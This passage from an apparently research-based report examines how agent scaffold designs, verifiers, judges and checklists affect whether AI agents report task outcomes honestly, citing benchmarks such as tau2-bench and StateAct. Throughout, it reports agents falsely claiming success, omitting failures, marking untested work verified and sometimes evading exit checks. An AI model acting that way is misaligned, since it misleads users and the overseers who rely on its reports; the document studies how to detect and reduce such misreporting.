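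Training a model in different scaffolds could encourage different habits, though the effects described here are possibilities rather than findings. In a single-path scaffold, the same model does the work and writes the report, so a score for the run affects both. If a subagent's score depends on its parent accepting the result, the subagent might learn to write whatever gets the result accepted. If a program reports the status, the model has no final report to exaggerate, but it could still learn to overstate its progress to the program.

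If such habits exist and persist when the model moves to another scaffold, the usual comparisons of designs could be misleading. Suppose a company trains a model almost entirely in a single-path scaffold that rewards confident endings. Researchers then test the model as a single-path agent and as a planner-executor agent, and it misreports equally often in both. They would conclude that the habit comes from the model and that the design doesn't matter, even though the model learned the habit while training in a single-path design.

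An effect of training can also be mistaken for an effect of the design. A model may misreport more in an unfamiliar scaffold only because it was never trained to report failure there. Familiarity could also explain why Claude and OpenAI models do best with different scaffolds, but Kapoor and colleagues compared those scaffolds only on accuracy and cost, and the models differ in many other ways.

To separate these effects, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks with the same grader, one in a single-path scaffold and the other in a planner-executor scaffold, and then test both copies in both scaffolds. If misreporting depended on the scaffold a copy was trained in, the habit would have come from training. If it depended on the scaffold used in the test, the current design would be responsible. No published experiment appears to have done this for honest reporting.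 Companies that train their own models could do it most easily. Outside researchers would probably have to use smaller open models, whose habits may differ from those of widely used models.

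## Which checks built into a design make reports more accurate?

The most reliable checks inspect the result itself, not the agent's account of it. Models that judge a run by reading the agent's conversation do much worse, and checklists work only if the agent follows them. A scaffold can add a check of the result to a single-path agent as easily as to a team of subagents.

Most of the evidence is about whether a check recognizes a failed run, not what the user reads. A check makes the report more accurate only if the scaffold acts on the verdict by sending the agent back to work, withholding the result or adding the verdict to the report. In the migration, a program could count the records in both databases and add "960 of 1,000 records present" to the agent's report.

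### When the customer can check too

The customer-service benchmark tau2-bench contains an accidental comparison. In its airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In its telecom tasks, the program that plays the customer can also check the state for itself. The failed runs that Advani classified differ sharply between the domains:

| Domain | Runs that failed | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
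|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 of 4,029 | 47–48% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

False successes made up about 10% of all runs in the airline and retail tasks, but only 0.4% in telecom. The customer's ability to check the result independently could explain the difference. If an agent says a phone works again and the customer can see that it doesn't, the agent has to try something else or admit that it failed.

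The gap is far too large to be chance, but tau2-bench has only one domain of this kind, so anything else that sets telecom apart could also explain it. Advani's phrase search may work better for refunds than for phone repairs. Telecom agents may also hand customers over to a human more often, which counts as an honest failure. Telecom had only 15 false successes, about two per model, which is too few to separate these explanations. Advani treats the effect of checking as a hypothesis.

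A better test would keep the telecom tasks the same but remove the customer's ability to check the agent's claims, or let retail customers look up their own orders. It should also record false claims throughout the conversation. The labels depend on the last message, so a false claim that the customer corrected earlier doesn't count. Telecom agents might make as many false claims as retail agents, with customers correcting them sooner.

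### Inspecting the result

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop agent with a "finish gate". When the agent declares the task finished, a fresh model run receives the user's request and access to the machine. It gets none of the agent's messages, plans or reasons for stopping, so a persuasive account can't influence it. It has to find and inspect the file or database that the request concerns. If something is missing, the agent goes back to work, for up to three rounds. In one run, the agent had to import 14 calendar events. A copy in the downloads folder was complete, but the gate found only 8 events in the calendar itself.

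The gate still passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. It reliably caught missing or misplaced files but rarely caught wrong values, because it had no correct answers to compare them with. StateAct fully completed only 29 of 108 tasks, so at least 70% of the results the gate accepted had some flaw. These figures leave out failures that the gate found and the agent then repaired, so they understate the gate's value. In the migration, this kind of gate would probably catch 40 missing records, but it might miss dates in which the conversion had swapped the day and month.

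The checker also has to look in the right place. *VeriCUA* (2026) compared three checkers on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks. A model judge accepted 15.4% of the failed runs, and automatically generated scripts accepted 16.9%. Such scripts can query the wrong location if they are written without first inspecting the app. VeriCUA's own checker, which explores the app first, accepted 7.7% of the failed runs. It also declined to decide in 18% of runs, which can lower the rate of false acceptances. A scaffold could report these undecided runs to the user as "could not confirm".

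Sometimes the agent already has the evidence it needs to report accurately. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code and Codex controlled robots. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed runs, and Codex did so in 70.9%. A fresh judge, given only the final images that the agent had already seen, recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents made most of the claims without looking at the scene again, so requiring another look might help. But the results don't show how often the judge would wrongly reject a success, which matters because a judge that rejected everything would also catch every false claim.

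Telling the robot agents which individual actions had failed helped much less. It lowered the share of failed runs that ended with the agent claiming completion from 87.5% to 81.2%, and automatic retries lowered it to 75.0%. Those percentages match 14, 13 and 12 out of 16, so the differences may be only one or two runs. An agent can also carry out every action correctly and still fail the task.

### How well can a judge detect false success?

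When a scaffold can't inspect the result, developers often have another model read the transcript. Advani tested how well this detects false success, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a detector that scores each run by how likely it is to be a false success, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success scores higher than a randomly chosen true success, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The measure doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

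Advani tested five judge models with five different prompts on tau2-bench. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed, scored 0.64. Giving that model the full task specification didn't help. Advani examined three of the judges more closely. They gave lower failure scores to runs that ended in confident language, regardless of the outcome, so they were relying on the report they were supposed to check. But confident language can't be the only problem, because the judges still scored at most 0.61 when they received only the user's requests and the tool outputs.

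Much simpler classifiers did better. They count words and word pairs in a transcript and learn which ones distinguish false successes from true ones. On tasks outside the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. The table converts Advani's results to 1,000 runs that ended in a true or false success, about 70 of them false.

| Runs flagged for human review | False successes caught | False alarms | False successes missed |
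|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 14 | 34 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 200 | 62 | 138 | 8 |

When each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison exaggerates the gap. The judge's published figures imply that about 45% of its test runs were false successes, so flagging 10% of the runs could catch at most 22% of the false successes. The AUROC comparison doesn't have this problem.

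The classifiers also transferred poorly to new domains. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to at most about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83. Advani also rewrote the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style, which changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in roughly 20–25% of cases. These classifiers can help a person decide which runs to check, but they aren't accurate enough to replace the person's check.

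A newer experiment on tau2-bench had somewhat better results with a model as verifier. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, had the agent's own model read up to the last eight messages of a retail run and accept or reject the result, without access to the database. It rejected 83 of 137 failed runs (61%) and 16 of 92 successful ones (17%). For a yes-or-no check with these rates,

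AUROC = (1 + 0.61 − 0.17) / 2 = 0.72

The verifier reduced wrong runs that still passed from 57% to 21% of all runs, and it cost less than one cent extra per run.

It may have caught fewer false claims than the 61% suggests, because Zhang and colleagues counted any run that ended normally as a claim of completion, whatever the agent had told the customer. Some of the 83 rejected runs may therefore have been honest failures, which are easy to recognize because the agent admits them. Rejecting a run also doesn't undo it, so a mistaken refund stays in the database unless someone reverses it.

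### Linking claims to evidence

A scaffold can also require evidence for every claim in the report. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) scores agents by a rule of this kind, which in simplified form is

Q ⊆ supports(e₁) ∪ supports(e₂) ∪ … ∪ supports(eₙ)

Here Q is the set of relevant claims in the report, and e₁ to eₙ are the records the report cites. A record counts only if the agent received it and it passes checks on its version and content. In coding tasks, for example, the tests must have passed on the version the agent submitted, so a test run from before the last edit isn't enough.

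Evidence can go out of date as work continues. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) compared two versions of a coding system, with 510 runs each, and counted how often an agent marked its work "verified" without a relevant check after the last change. In the first phase of the work, the new version reduced such claims from 13 to 5. Over the complete runs, which included work that agents resumed later, the old version had 22 such claims and the new one had 32, a difference that could be due to chance.

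A rule that requires evidence for every claim also can't detect what the report leaves out. An agent could cite evidence that it exported 1,000 records and emailed every customer, but mislead the user by never mentioning the 40 that failed to load. To reveal such omissions, the record of the work has to start with the task's requirements and show which ones have no evidence.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system for human reviewers that starts from an agent's claims. The system runs alongside the agent and copies its messages, tool calls and results. A model then groups these records into steps and links each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. In one case study, Codex analyzed air-quality data, and its first script crashed. A reviewer could trace the final report back through the plot and tables to the crash, the repair and the successful second run. In another,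 the agent added a function to a software library. It mentioned only one passing run in its final status, but the links showed which tests covered which behavior.

These two cases show what a reviewer can look up, but Kim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers caught more false reports. The copied records are exact, but a model infers the links and can get them wrong, so reviewers can still view the original records in the interface.

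Links also help only if someone follows them. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tested agents that inherited notes from earlier work. The notes linked to their evidence, but the agents could check only a few of them. When a note stated a constraint as settled, agents followed its link in only about a fifth of runs. If a newer record had withdrawn the constraint, about three quarters of their decisions still followed the outdated version. A parent agent given a subagent's report with links may be just as likely to accept it unchecked.

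For file reviews, a program could build a record from the requirements without using a model. Smyth and colleagues compiled lists of untouched files from tool logs, but only after the runs, to score the reports. A scaffold could produce the same list before the agent writes its report and attach it for the user. The user would then not have to trust the agent's memory of what it had read, though the experiment did not test this approach.

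### A running list of requirements

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, tested a record that starts from the requirements. They collected 215 research questions whose answers had to meet at least three conditions. Search agents often gave an answer without evidence for every condition, which they call "illusory completion". An agent might assert without evidence that a condition held, overlook evidence against it, keep repeating the same searches, or stop without considering the condition.

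The LiveLedger tool updates a list after every search, marking each condition for each candidate answer as satisfied, refuted or unknown. The agent receives the list before its next step. An answer in the table below is "underverified" if at least one condition lacks support.

| Agent | Underverified answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct with GPT-OSS-120B | 76.3% | 39.1% |
| The same, made to search longer | 52.9% | 41.3% |
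| The same, with LiveLedger | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| ReAct with GPT-OSS-20B | 62.8% | 36.3% |
| The same, with LiveLedger | 57.7% | 41.4% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| The same, with LiveLedger | 51.4% | 58.9% |

With the larger GPT-OSS model, making the agent search longer reduced underverified answers almost as much as LiveLedger did. LiveLedger had a clearer advantage in accuracy, and it also needed fewer steps than the plain agent. Tongyi DeepResearch, which already had extensive training in web research, gained little on either measure.

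Part of the reduction from 76.3% to 49.8% may also come from how it was measured. GPT-OSS-120B both maintained the list during the run and judged afterward whether each condition had support, so it could have made the same mistakes in both roles. In a sample, human reviewers agreed with 93% of its classifications. The gain in correct answers doesn't depend on those classifications, because GPT-5 graded the answers.

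An underverified answer is not necessarily a false report, because it can be correct and the agent could disclose which conditions it had not confirmed. Ko and colleagues used the list only to guide the search. Printing the list's final state next to the answer would show the user which conditions were still unknown, even if the agent didn't disclose them.

### Checklists, reviewers and fresh workers

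Agents often stop before finishing their work. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act as patients' advocates, 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent called the "finish" function with required work still undone. Only 219 runs reached the action limit. Incomplete runs produced 32% of the summaries that clearly claimed completion.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried several versions of an exit check with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Written instructions to be thorough and not stop early often had no effect. An exit checklist, which made the agent review whether it had followed all its instructions, helped somewhat, and requiring the agent to start a reviewer subagent helped further. He also had to program the scaffold to stop the agent from exiting until it confirmed that it had completed the checklist, and to make it restart the checklist whenever it fixed something.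 Agents still sometimes evaded these checks.

Greenblatt also found it useful to take some control away from the working agent. An outer planner split the job into smaller tasks, reviewed what each worker had done and issued a new task for anything missing. Giving the missing work to a new worker with an empty context often helped. In some cases, several agents attempted the same task in parallel and a reviewer chose the best result. Differences between the results showed where more work was needed.

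These measures mostly solved his problem with unfinished work, but they made the agents slower and their output more bloated. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps. Without one, the agent still skipped parts of the task. He settled on a shorter checklist with separate checks outside the agent.

The reviewers often believed a worker's flattering description of its results, and they missed more problems when the worker had written their instructions. They did better when Greenblatt told them to distrust existing descriptions and named the kind of cheating to look for. So the scaffold, not the worker, should probably write the reviewer's instructions. As with his other observations, Greenblatt reports no measured misreporting rate for any of these remedies.

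The program that decides when to stop can also run outside the agent. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), changing the prompt still left the agent free to approve its own result, so an external loop took over that decision. In one run, the loop made the agent try more combinations and then certified that none justified replacing the original baseline, so the extra work could end without a claim of success.

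### Anthropic's experience with long-running agents

*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, ZenML's summary of a November 2025 post by Anthropic's engineers, lists two similar problems that affect reports when agents build large programs. Agents that joined a project after work had begun saw the existing progress and declared the whole project finished, and agents marked features as complete without testing them from start to finish. The engineers had an initial agent expand the user's request into a list of testable features. For a copy of the claude.ai website, this produced more than 200 features, each with test steps and a field for whether it passed. A later agent could compare its work with the list, but if it filled in the field itself, it could still get it wrong.

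In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness in which a separate evaluator judged whether the work was done. A planner wrote the specification, a generator built the program in stages, and the evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed on the criteria for calling it done. One stage of a program for making video games had 27 criteria. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the stage failed and the generator received a list of problems.

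The post compares this harness with a single agent given the same one-sentence request for the game maker. In the single agent's version, the game didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. One pair of runs can't show how much the evaluator contributed, because the harness also had a planner and attempted a more ambitious program.

The separate evaluator was lenient by default. Early versions found real problems in the work, then rationalized approving it anyway. The evaluator's grades seemed reasonable only after several rounds of prompt changes, and even then it missed bugs in less obvious features. According to the post, though, making a separate evaluator skeptical is much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

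A check can also stop being worth running when a better model arrives. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator checked the program only at the end of the build, and it was unnecessary for tasks the model could do reliably alone. It still helped on harder tasks, for instance by finding that the audio recording button in a music program switched on and off without recording anything.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives another example of a fix that became outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it approached its context limit, so the engineers added resets, where a fresh agent took over using written notes. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this in their work, and they removed the resets from the newer harness. Greenblatt still saw Opus 4.5 finish early, so a fix can become unnecessary for one kind of work before another.

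### Which checks depend on how the task is divided?

Most of these checks would work just as well for a single-path agent. A program can count database records the same way whether one agent or six loaded them. The agents that used LiveLedger worked in single-path loops, and LEDGER can run alongside any agent that exposes its records.

| Check | Does it need a divided task? | What changes when the task is divided |
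|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the final state | No | It must cover the combined result, not just each part |
| Record of claims or requirements | No | It must include the subagents' logs |
| Separate reviewer at the end | No | It needs the original request and the raw results |
| Exit checklist | No | Each agent may check only its own part |
| Checks between stages | Yes | Someone must define the stages and what each should produce |
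| Fresh worker for missing work | Yes | Someone must notice the gap and hand over what is left |

The best evidence for treating checks separately from task division comes from Zhang and colleagues, who varied planning and verification separately. In one retail experiment, agents given a plan written for the task had a success rate 7 percentage points higher (90% uncertainty interval 1 to 13) than agents given an equally long text of shuffled policy words. In another experiment, adding only a verifier to the plain agent reduced the rate of wrong results that passed by 48.4 percentage points in matched comparisons. Adding both planning and verification reduced it by 49.8 points but added about twelve times as much cost, so nearly all the protection against accepting unfinished work came from the verifier. The plans were prewritten, so the experiment did not test a full planner-executor agent.

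The same check can work less well in a tree-search agent, because each additional branch gives an unreliable verifier another chance to accept a wrong result. In any design, the scaffold also needs a way to report a rejection. If "success" is the only available status, as may have been the case for some agents on AppWorld, the user won't learn that the verifier correctly rejected a result.

A fresh worker adds a handover that a single-path agent would not have. In the migration, the planner might notice the 40 missing records and assign them to a new worker. If the worker repairs 30 and returns "Invalid dates corrected", the final report can omit the other 10 unless something counts the records again.
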